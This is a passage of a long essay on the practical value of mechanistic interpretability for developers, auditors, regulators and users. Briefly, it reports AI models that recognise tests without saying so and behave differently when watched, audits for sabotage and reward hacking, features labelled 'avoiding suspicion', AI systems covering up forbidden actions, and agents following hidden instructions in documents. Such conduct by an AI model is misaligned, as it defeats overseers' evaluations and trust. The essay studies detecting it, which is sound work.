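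The features may have done badly because their labels were poor. Wu and colleagues took the labels from an automatic system and acknowledged that it often described words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags people had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums about subjects such as cooking, physics and sport. For several forums, the features labelled this way steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, had done in AxBench, though prompting still worked better.

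This is an improvement, but it does not show that SAE features in general are as good as fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from each forum, and the LoRA figure came from AxBench's own list of concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that some topics were easier. They reply that easier topics alone would not explain why the two methods mostly closed the gap in including the concept. They still describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and think it is more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product.

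Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about SAEs. Its researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving SAEs lower priority after disappointing results, according to Hendrycks and Hiscott in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

AxBench tests one direction at a time and DeepMind's detection task tested features, so none of this work directly tests circuits. The results matter for circuits built from SAE features, since a circuit can hardly be clearer than its parts, but they do not show whether the account of GPT-2 small's attention heads is correct or useful.

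*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes MIB, a benchmark released by Mueller and colleagues in 2025, as comparing methods for finding circuits and, separately, methods for finding where a model holds a particular variable. MIB can help researchers choose a method, but a developer would still need another experiment to learn whether a circuit found this way leads to a better repair than retraining.

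### Telling a developer what to do

Orgad and colleagues want the field to judge its work partly by such experiments. They call a piece of interpretability research actionable if its findings guide decisions towards some goal outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. They rate this on two scales:

- **Concreteness** is how exactly the research specifies an action. "This could inform safety research" is near the bottom, and instructions detailed enough to carry out are at the top.
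- **Validation** is how well evidence supports the action. An untested suggestion scores low, and an experiment showing a useful result outside interpretability scores high.

They place two studies low on both scales: the one on how GPT-2 small chooses names and the one that introduced the ACDC search program. They still think such work laid the foundations for later circuit research. SHIFT should score much higher, because it specifies which features to remove and measures how removing them changes the classifier's errors.

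Many circuit studies are much less useful to developers. Orgad and colleagues complain that someone debugging a failure needs clearer findings than "layers 7 and 9 interact together". Suppose the bank's developer is told this about a network that gives some applicants absurdly high scores. The developer would know which layers to inspect, but not whether to change the training data, remove a feature or leave both layers alone. A more useful finding would be that a feature in layer 7 responds to a missing postcode and that layer 9 uses that feature as a sign of risk. The developer could then fix the form, or switch off the feature and check the scores again.

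What counts as useful depends on the audience, and Orgad and colleagues distinguish five:

| Audience | What they might do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data, or remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points, and methods for changing behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in a particular application | Explanations of the model's errors |
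| Domain experts and practitioners | Check the reasoning and improve their working methods | Explanations in terms of their own field |
| End users | Trust or override an output, or adjust their own behaviour | A simple rationale, and controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

Zednik would count the first two groups as developers, but they may be able to do very different things. Most circuit methods require the model's weights and activations. An engineer who builds a loan service on a company's private model may be able to change the prompt and nothing else, so even an excellent circuit would have to go to the company that owns the model. (The table has no row for the loan applicant, unless the applicant also uses the system.)

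Orgad and colleagues propose comparing research meant to change a model's behaviour with prompting and fine-tuning. They call comparing it only with other interpretability methods "grading on a curve". They also ask whether a finding holds for other models and inputs, and whether a change leaves unrelated abilities intact. SHIFT did well against the alternatives tested and worked on two models. But it was tested only on classifying professors and nurses, and the accuracies do not show how removing 55 features would affect Pythia's other abilities. Such side effects hardly matter in a classifier with one job but would matter a great deal in a chatbot.

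### Should researchers aim at repairs?

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that better standards will solve the field's problems. They think neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following each molecule. They find it unlikely that anyone could compress the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights can fill terabytes, into a paragraph. If someone could, the model could presumably have been far simpler. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

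Most of the listed failures involve older techniques or single neurons, but one is a circuit study. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months examining how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, performs one task. They found components that seemed responsible, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

The compression argument is strong against attempts to explain a whole model, but a developer usually wants to fix one fault. SHIFT required a person to judge 67 features, not to summarise everything Pythia had learned. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because researchers tend to find circuits by averaging over typical examples, whereas a developer may be looking for a fault that affects one applicant in 100,000.

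Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without first tracing the mechanism. They credit it with making models more honest and more resistant to attack. AxBench did not test those uses, but it included a technique from the paper that introduced representation engineering. That technique scored 0.127 on steering, slightly below SAE features. If performing poorly compared with prompting counts against mechanistic work, it should count against representation engineering too.

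A milder response is to keep studying networks' internals but choose problems differently. Orgad and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda (who led the modular addition study) and others, which favours solving specific problems over reverse-engineering models for its own sake. Researchers would work on proxy tasks, smaller problems that stand in for the one they care about, and quickly drop methods that do not help. A proxy for removing a hidden bias might be removing a known one from a classifier like that in the SHIFT experiment, where researchers can measure whether the bias has gone.

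David Bau, one of the researchers behind SHIFT, defends work driven by curiosity. He argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful, so judging them by immediate results could end promising work too early. Orgad and colleagues do not think every study needs a practical benefit, and some of their examples support Bau's argument. One is the 2021 study that described MLP blocks as key-value memories, which recommended no particular action but later inspired methods for editing a model's facts.

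Bau's even better example is induction heads, the attention heads that let transformers copy repeated text. According to Orgad and colleagues, research on these heads showed how transformers could learn from examples in their input, and revealed an ability that a rival family of networks lacked. This influenced the design of Mamba, a newer member of that family. Explaining a circuit in one network therefore helped developers build a different network, not repair the original. Zednik's test would miss that benefit because it is limited to changes in the system under study.

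Such successes are easy to pick afterwards, and we can't tell from them how many other studies led nowhere. Orgad and colleagues cite a survey by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas, and rarely for changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model. That is compatible with Bau's view, since ideas may take years to become useful, but it gives a developer with a fault to fix today little reason to start with a circuit study before trying a new prompt or better training data.

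## Can auditors and regulators rely on a circuit explanation?

Zednik's term "examiner" covers both finding out what is wrong with a system and deciding whether it meets a rule. Examiners usually make that decision from documents written by the company that sells the system.

Someone looking for a fault can use an unreliable method as long as they can check its results. For example, if a circuit suggests that the bank's network penalises applicants whose postcode is missing, the investigator can delete the postcode from a hundred applications and see whether the scores get worse. If the scores stay the same, the suggestion was wrong, but the investigator has lost only an afternoon.

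A regulator who accepts a circuit explanation as evidence of compliance takes a bigger risk, because other people will rely on the conclusion and the company that supplied it wanted it to be true. So it matters whether a second competent analyst studying the same network would reach the same conclusion.

### Looking for faults

Anthropic examines its own models before releasing them and publishes the results in reports called system cards. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the assessment covered sabotage, reward hacking (scoring well by a route the developers did not intend) and the model's ability to recognise tests, among other things. Anthropic tried three interpretability methods as practical tools in the assessment: attribution graphs, the method that traced the path from Dallas to Austin; SAE features; and activation oracles, which use a language model to answer questions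 about another model's activations.

The same audit also used a newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of the model under study learns to turn an activation into a written description, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately, so the description has to carry information about it. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, although in the researchers' tests they became more informative during training.

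In the audit, these descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Behavioural tests alone could easily miss this, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass that test, and its written reasoning may not reveal why. The researchers also checked their case studies with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents had to investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. That is encouraging for auditors, who may not get the training data either. But an investigation is easier to score when somebody has planted the fault than when nobody knows whether there is one.

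A description of this kind only partly answers a how-question. It reports an intermediate state, such as "this looks like a test", but does not trace how the model reached that state or how the state affected the output. The internal analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model whose system card Anthropic published in April 2026, seems to have worked similarly. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the methods, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The researchers then used gradients to estimate how much a slight change in each feature would change the output, and picked out the features that mattered. Some had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Like the SHIFT repair, this method requires readable features with known effects, but not a map of the connections between them.

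Companies still seem to rely most on behavioural tests when deciding whether to release a model. The summary that opens Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports mainly on the model's behaviour: how often it refused harmful requests, how well it performed in cyber tests, and how often it followed malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading. Internal analysis is most useful for the questions these tests leave open, and so far readable states and features have been more prominent in that work than complete circuits.

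Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding networks by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now gives more attention to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less. Another is the need to explain why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

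Lindsey says the main question in an incident investigation is often what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of the situation led to its decision. Zednik would count the first as a question about an intermediate state, and so as part of a how-question. This supports the view that examiners need how-answers in these investigations.

### What outside auditors can examine

The people in these examples were mostly examining their own employer's models. Outsiders have some access, but less. The blogger Zvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, which evaluates AI models, tested an early version of an Anthropic model that was better at AI research than the version released. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Zvi thinks this undermines Anthropic's decision that its model had not crossed one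 of the company's own risk thresholds.

According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. OpenAI has brought in evaluators that Zvi's *AI #195* calls "somewhat embedded".

An outside examiner can challenge a company's conclusion without a circuit, by testing the model, measuring its effects on the company's work, or finding a gap in the argument. But an evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies cannot check a company's circuit and has to take it on trust. Models with public weights are an exception, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and some trained autoencoders for studying them.

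### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act is the most obvious source of rules that a circuit explanation might help to satisfy. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among these, so the bank's network would probably qualify. The requirements were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

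The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. A bank that builds its own system would be both. Article 11 (text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*) requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies and give the authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some products before sale, the information they need to check this.

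Annex IV lists the minimum contents. Most of the list in the European Commission's *Annex IV* page can be sorted by Zednik's questions, with two further rows for training and for the defence of decisions:

| Question | What the documentation must include |
|---|---|
| What? | The expected output, accuracy overall and for particular groups of people, and dated and signed test reports |
| Why? | The origin and main characteristics of the training data, and potentially discriminatory impacts |
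| How? | The "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, and how the software components feed into one another |
| Where? | The hardware on which the system is intended to run |
| How was it trained? | The steps in its development, including how people labelled and cleaned the data |
| Can the provider defend it? | The rationale for the main design choices and any trade-offs |

The sorting is rough, but it shows that a circuit explanation could supply little of what is on the list. A provider can measure accuracy for different groups by running the system, and can describe the training data without examining the network's internals.

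"General logic" is the phrase in the Annex that could most plausibly cover circuits. Read broadly, it means the procedure the network has learned, which is what a circuit study tries to find. But the phrase appears under "design specifications", next to the design choices and what the system is designed to optimise. People design a network's architecture and training objective, but not the circuits that result. On a narrower reading, then, "general logic" covers only the architecture and objective, which a provider could describe without ever looking for a circuit. This reading seems to fit the wording better, and the Annex does not mention circuits or any interpretability method. Regulators could still decide to ask for more.

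According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who supervise a system while it is in use must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when something goes wrong, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking account of "the interpretation tools and methods available". Annex IV requires the provider to assess which technical measures would help them do so.

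These supervisors are closer to Zednik's operators and executors than to his examiners. The examiner's job is to check that they have what they need, and the best check may be to watch a loan officer deal with some doubtful scores. A correct circuit that the officer can't use would do little to satisfy Article 14. (Article 86, which gives some affected people a right to an explanation, raises separate problems.)

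### When analysts make different choices

An experiment released as a preprint in August 2026 tested how much a statement about a circuit in a provider's documentation would depend on the analyst. The experiment was pre-registered, meaning that the author fixed the design and the criteria for success before running it.

The experiment looked for circuits in GPT-2 small for the task of choosing between names like John and Mary. It varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to switch components off and how to score the result. Every option came from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could have defended any of them. Combining the options gave 15,840 specifications, each a complete set of choices. For each circuit found, a program wrote a statement in a fixed form suited to Annex IV, using the same rules every time so that differences in wording could not come from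 a human writer. The statement depended on roughly where in the network's layers the circuit lay and how large it was.

Only 7,561 specifications led to a statement. Two of these picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time, and the most common statement came from only 41.1% of the 7,561.

The first of these figures is called the flip rate, F. If N analysts each make a claim, and n of them make a particular claim, then

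F = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all the claims) / N(N − 1)

Suppose six of ten analysts say a behaviour arises in the early layers and four say it arises in the late ones. Then F = 1 − (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9) = 1 − 42/90, or about 0.53. Counting pairs gives the same result, since 6 × 4 = 24 of the 45 possible pairs of analysts disagree.

So the flip rate can be above one half even when one claim has a clear majority. The observed rate of 73.2% is close to the rate of about 75% that four equally popular claims would produce.

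Standardising the most important choice, the measure of the circuit's performance, reduced the flip rate only to 59.4%. Circuit size made a bigger difference. Leaving size out of the statement and comparing only circuits of equal size reduced the rate to 27.1% of pairs, which was still above the limit set in advance. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how large the circuit is, which a regulator may not care about. Statements meant for affected people also varied, with a flip rate of 39.5% even in their coarsest form.

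Part of the trouble may lie in the basic measurements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied scores that measure how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given component. They found that these scores vary a great deal from one input to the next, even when computed exactly, so a component has no single fixed effect. They conclude that finding a circuit is statistical estimation, which would mean that a circuit reported without a measure of uncertainty is like a poll reported without a margin of error.

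### A test for filing a claim

The experiment also came with a proposed test for deciding whether a claim is stable enough to file with a regulator:

1. List the choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each.
2. Publish a program that turns any circuit into a claim. It must follow fixed rules, which excludes a language model.
3. Run all the combinations and work out what share of them give the most common claim.
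4. Choose a tolerance, α. The claim passes if that share is at least 1 − α.
5. Report the flip rate and how many combinations failed to produce a claim.

A regulator who accepted 10% dissent would require a share of 90%. The name-choosing circuits reached 41.1%, so they would pass only if the regulator accepted 58.9% dissent.

This is practical because the provider has to show that the analysts' choices hardly matter, so the regulator doesn't have to decide whose were right. It is also feasible for a small model, though searches on larger ones take a lot of compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time to extract their circuits from five fairly small models.

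However, the test measures agreement, and analysts can agree on a claim that means very little. The experiment compared real circuits with random ones of the same size, measured by the number of connections. The table gives the flip rates for some of the sizes:

| Connections in the circuit | Real circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 50 | 46.4% | 73.1% |
| 200 | 51.2% | 63.7% |
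| 500 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

At small sizes, the real circuits gave steadier statements than the random ones, so the search methods picked up something about the network. From 500 to 2,000 connections, the random circuits were steadier. Presumably a thousand random connections are spread across all the layers, so the program describes every such circuit in the same way. That description would pass the filing test perfectly, even though nobody would learn anything about the model from it. A regulator who used the test would also need to check whether random circuits pass it.

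The experiment has other limits, most of which its author reports. More than half of the specifications (52.3%) produced no statement, and the failures were spread unevenly, so the results over-represent some ways of measuring performance. One of the software library's seven search objectives did not run on the library's own standard task. The experiment also left out at least one defensible way of switching components off because the library did not include it.

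The most important limitation is that the experiment covers one small model and one task. When the preprint appeared, the author had planned a repetition on Pythia-160M and specified what would confirm or refute the result, but had not yet run it. The 73.2% figure therefore describes only GPT-2 small choosing names, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the error rate of circuit studies in general.

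### Does a regulator need to know which layers?

A regulator would learn little from the statement "the model does this with a small circuit in its early layers", even if every analyst agreed on it. Like the report that the bank's network handles birthplace in layers 10 to 12, the statement gives only a location.

This makes the result less damaging to circuit studies than it first appears. The important claim in the original study of GPT-2 small was that the model suppresses the repeated name and copies the other one. Analysts who found different heads in different layers might still have agreed on that. But a claim about steps has more parts than a claim about layers, so analysts have more to disagree about. It also requires a person to interpret the components, which adds a source of variation that the experiment deliberately removed. These results don't show whether claims about steps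 would be more or less stable.

A useful follow-up would be to give several analysts the same model and ask them a regulator's question, such as whether the network forms a category that amounts to "born abroad" and uses it to raise the score. The analysts could then compare their answers without comparing layers.

### Several explanations that all pass

Even if everyone agreed on the method, it might not lead to a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, use the statistical term "identifiable" for cases where only one explanation passes the accepted tests. They studied networks small enough for a computer to go through a huge number of possible explanations.

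Their main example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. There are several ways to compute it. One procedure checks that at least one input is on and that the two are not both on, and outputs yes if both checks succeed. Another checks whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is, and outputs yes if either check succeeds.

The two procedures give the same answers but pass through different intermediate states. When both inputs are on, one of the checks in the first procedure succeeds, while both checks in the second fail. The researchers tested each procedure by changing an intermediate value in it, making the matching change in the network, and seeing whether the outputs still agreed. Both procedures passed perfectly, so the test did not show which one the network follows. In total, the researchers found 159 ways of matching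 the two procedures to parts of this network.

Starting from circuits gave even more explanations. The network contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR without error, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical steps. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. Simplicity could not single out one of them.

This is a more serious problem for the how-question than disagreement about layers. When Hupkes and colleagues compared two strategies for arithmetic, the intermediate totals supported one over the other. The XOR result shows that such a comparison can support both candidates equally, at least if researchers are free to choose which neurons represent which step.

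For an auditor, the danger is selective reporting. If one acceptable explanation of the bank's network included a step that seems to represent being born abroad and another did not, the bank could file the second without lying. An auditor would want to know how many explanations the bank had considered and whether they agreed on the legally relevant point.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the system, and several explanations may do that equally well. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The pragmatic view suits someone looking for a fault, because a repair either works or fails. It suits a regulator less well when the rule forbids a particular kind of reasoning, since two explanations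 could predict the same scores but differ on whether the network broke the rule.

These findings all come from tiny networks, and Méloux and colleagues warn that large language models may be different. Their evidence on scale is mixed. The number of explanations grew rapidly as they enlarged the networks, from a median of 38 to 910,000 when they started their search from circuits. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in bigger models has to show why.

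### Different circuits, same mechanism?

The best reply to these worries is that different circuits may describe the same mechanism, just as two accurate maps of a city may leave out different streets. If so, an auditor could ignore the differences.

The 75 copying circuits support this reply. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that most of the circuits could substitute for one another. They also swapped internal activations between runs on common and rare words, and the model still copied correctly. They found the same pattern in a smaller study of subject-verb agreement. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. They confirmed that the two rules used different components and that their method detected the difference.

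The multiplicity experiment is evidence against the reply for the name-choosing circuits. Any two of these circuits shared very few connections, with a median overlap of 4%. They were both right or both wrong on only about 60% of the examples, and most of that agreement could have been chance. Two unrelated circuits that are each right 70% of the time would both be right on 49% of the examples and both wrong on 9%, so they would agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

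This objection is weaker than it sounds. About a third of the circuits had just ten connections, whereas those of Bayat Makou and colleagues had roughly 400 to 3,500. Accuracy in the name-choosing experiment ranged from 51% for small circuits to 95% for large ones. If the task is to prefer one of two names, 51% is hardly better than chance, and any agreement between two circuits that perform near chance would be uninformative. A careful auditor would reject such circuits before comparing them.

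The large circuits agreed on up to 92% of the examples, but even they did not tend to fail on the same ones. This could happen if each circuit contained most of the same mechanism but lacked a different small part of it. Kappa compares the circuits' mistakes, so it cannot rule this out.

Both results can be right, because copying circuits that one method finds on different words seem to share a mechanism, while circuits of very different sizes found by many methods may not. The disagreement about failures should still worry an auditor looking for rare faults, because two circuits could match the model equally well on average but lead to different predictions about the one applicant in 100,000. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select. That should give a steadier circuit, though it may discard connections that matter only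 in unusual cases.

### Checking somebody else's circuit

An auditor who receives a circuit needs a list of things to check. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that the field has no agreed list and should develop one.

Peer review is not always enough to establish which circuit explanation is correct. Two peer-reviewed papers, one of them *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the same behaviour in a neural network by different mechanisms. A third paper later showed that each was partly right, and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare directly. A regulator who had to approve a medical device after the second paper but before the third would have had no good way to choose between the two explanations.

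The checks they give as examples are sensible and fairly general:

- Test the explanation on new data and on altered inputs, because a plausible account may fail outside the examples that suggested it.
- Use random or complete samples, and report the failures as well as the successes.
- Apply the method to a random or scrambled model. If it finds an equally convincing circuit there, the original finding means little.
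- Intervene on the components, since a correlation does not show that they cause the behaviour.
- For patching experiments, try several kinds of corrupted prompt and record how much the results change.

The third check would catch a claim that passes the filing test because random circuits pass it too. The last check resembles a small version of the multiplicity experiment.

Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop fuller guidelines on a shared website, where people could also post failed replications, small corrections and other results that never become papers. They also want a record of which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that an auditor could see which other claims are in doubt if one result turns out to be wrong. Their precedents are existing standards for grading or reporting evidence in medicine and biology.

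They say that nobody should trust such a system until people have tried it, and that passing a checklist does not prove a study right. The AI Act's requirements for credit systems will apply from December 2027, and it is doubtful whether a volunteer website could produce settled standards by then. Until it does, a regulator can reasonably treat a circuit as supporting evidence and give more weight to tests that its own staff can repeat.

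### Agents and their logs

Many newer systems carry out long tasks on their own. A loan agent might read an application, look up the applicant's records, ask another service for a credit report, and email a decision. If it wrongly refuses someone, the error could have occurred at any of these steps. A document it read might have contained a hidden instruction, which the agent followed as though it came from the bank.

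In their survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) expect legal compliance to depend mostly on records of what happened: the inputs, calls to other software, approvals and outcomes. They contrast these records with the agent's written reasoning, which other researchers have found does not reliably show how a model reached its answer. They think present methods are far from giving a full mechanistic account of an agent's behaviour over a long task, but that researchers could usefully study particular mechanisms, such as those involved in following harmful instructions.

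In Zednik's terms, an auditor can use a good log to answer a how-question about the whole agent, because the log records the lookups and emails between the application and the decision. It does not explain the workings of the model inside each step, but many investigations will not need that explanation. If the log shows that the agent fetched the wrong person's credit report, the auditor has found the fault and does not need to examine the model.

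A log is less useful when the agent had the right information and still did something strange. The auditor can replay that step with small changes to the input, and may discover what caused the behaviour. If the behaviour disappears whenever the model detects that it is being tested, replaying the step may not reveal the cause, and the auditor will need someone who can examine the model's activations.

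## What do circuit studies offer people who use a system or are judged by it?

An auditor who wants to know what a model is doing internally can at least ask a specialist to examine its activations. The clerk, the loan officer, the refused applicant and the earlier customers whose records the bank used to train its network rarely have that option. They see a score, perhaps with a sentence or chart beside it. A circuit study would help them only if it gave them information they need and could not get more easily another way.

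Some researchers doubt that circuit studies could help people who use a system or are judged by it. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), Dhar, Brandl and colleagues match six kinds of explanation to the people they think each suits best. They assign circuit tracing only to developers. They assign counterfactuals, which describe a change in the input that would have changed the result, to operators, auditors and the people affected by a decision. These matches are based on their own judgement rather than a test. They also class circuit tracing as a way to explain a model's general behaviour, although Anthropic's Dallas graph explains a single answer. An explanation for an applicant would also have to explain a single result.

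### Operators and the inside of a chatbot

Zednik gives operators the what-question. A page of instructions answers it for the clerk at the bank, and a circuit would add nothing.

The what-question is harder for people who use a chatbot, because they can type anything and the reply gives few clues to what the model took into account. For example, they may not realise that the model has access only to its weights and the text it is given. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to teach such facts by letting people experiment on a model's internal states.

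PatchLens is a website that lets people who cannot program use two techniques from mechanistic interpretability, patching and the logit lens. The logit lens treats a state from an intermediate layer as though it came from the last layer, which turns it into a ranked list of words. The screen shows a grid with a row for each token in the prompt, a column for each layer, and the top-ranked word in each cell.

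In the main example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The user runs the same prompt with the Eiffel Tower and clicks on a cell in layer 20, where "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. Dragging that cell onto the Colosseum grid replaces one activation, and the model answers "Paris". This shows that the information in the cell was enough to change the answer, but not that the information is only there or that the same cell matters for other prompts.

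Before building the PatchLens site, the researchers ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens through a programming notebook. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in their own prompts, but they could not tell how general it was. Several wanted to intervene on the model as well as observe it, so PatchLens includes patching.

In the main evaluation, the researchers randomly assigned 61 adults with no formal background in AI to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, a popular website that teaches the parts of a transformer using a small live model. The participants then answered 13 questions about how language models produce text.

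| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average rating of their own understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

The gap in correct answers could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, which leaves room for a sizeable advantage for Transformer Explainer but not for PatchLens. PatchLens users also seemed more likely to overrate themselves. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy on six of the nine topics, compared with one topic for Transformer Explainer users.

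The design of the sites partly explains the striking difference in prompts. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial demonstrates questions that people can adapt. To show that the model has no memory of earlier conversations, the tutorial supplies the prompt "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is". One participant tried this with a favourite kind of pet. This is a sensible way for an operator to investigate what a system does, but anyone can do it by typing into a chatbot and reading the reply. The evaluation did not test whether seeing the internal states added anything.

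It also did not test whether people used chatbots better afterwards. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting results on this question. In one experiment, a short lesson on how ChatGPT works did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore correct ones more often. In another, a two-hour workshop improved students' judgement of a chatbot's answers.

### Do explanations improve an executor's decisions?

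The loan officer has to decide when to rely on the score. An explanation should help the officer spot bad scores, but this only works if the officer reads it and can tell a good explanation from a poor one.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found that people often do neither. Their 283 online participants predicted which students would drop out of university, using real records of grades, family background and debts. For each student, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some participants got no explanation. Others saw highlighting, a bar chart or a written text showing which facts had counted most for or against the prediction. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 11 out of 15 cases to see how people dealt with its mistakes.

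Participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% of the time after seeing the AI's suggestion, but copying the AI every time would have made them right 73.3% of the time.

When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants changed their minds 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Written explanations persuaded participants with no experience of AI almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). Participants with experience of AI did better with the same explanations, switching 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong, but they still rejected about half of the good advice.

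The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the incorrect answer in one of the explanations, as a test. Of the people shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with all of them on that case, so the test mainly shows that people skim an explanation when they already agree with its conclusion. Across the whole experiment, participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it did not.

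The participants were not loan officers, and the explanations they saw listed important inputs instead of internal steps. But a busy officer would probably not read a circuit more carefully than a bar chart. A circuit would be more likely to help if it were used in the background to warn officers in the few cases where the network relied on something suspicious.

### A doctor's why-question

A doctor who uses a language model to read patient notes is also an executor. If the model warns that a patient is at risk of depression, the doctor might want to know whether the warning is based on what is in the notes or on the patient's gender or race.

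*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), by Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, looked for these influences inside an open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct. When the researchers asked the model to invent patients with particular diseases, it made 94% of those with multiple sclerosis female, although the US proportion is about 76%. They then took the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and patched it in at the name of the disease, at one middle layer. When they at least doubled its strength, every patient became male, and in their example the rest of the medical history hardly changed. Information about race was spread across more layers and was harder to alter.

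They then took 1,000 summaries of real hospital stays for women with anxiety, removed the gendered words, and used patching to make the model treat each patient as female or as male. It predicted a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when it treated the patients as female. In a similar comparison, it did so about 8 points more often for Black patients than for white ones, though that gap varied a lot with the wording of the question.

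A hospital could have found both differences without looking inside the model. When the researchers stated the patient's gender or race in the prompt, the differences were 3.6 and 4.3 points. The argument for looking inside is that a model can infer race from notes that never mention it, so deleting mentions of race does not remove its influence. Patching lets researchers vary what the model infers without changing the notes.

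Even so, a difference between groups may not be an error. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, for example. Finding out whether the model's predictions reflect illness or only a pattern in past diagnoses would require comparing them with patients' outcomes. Part of the answer to the doctor's why-question is therefore outside the network, as Zednik would expect.

The follow-up study gives a stronger reason to examine a model's internals. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) searched two Gemma-2 models for SAE features that predicted a patient's race from hospital discharge notes. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In each model, the feature that best predicted race responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine use and imprisonment.

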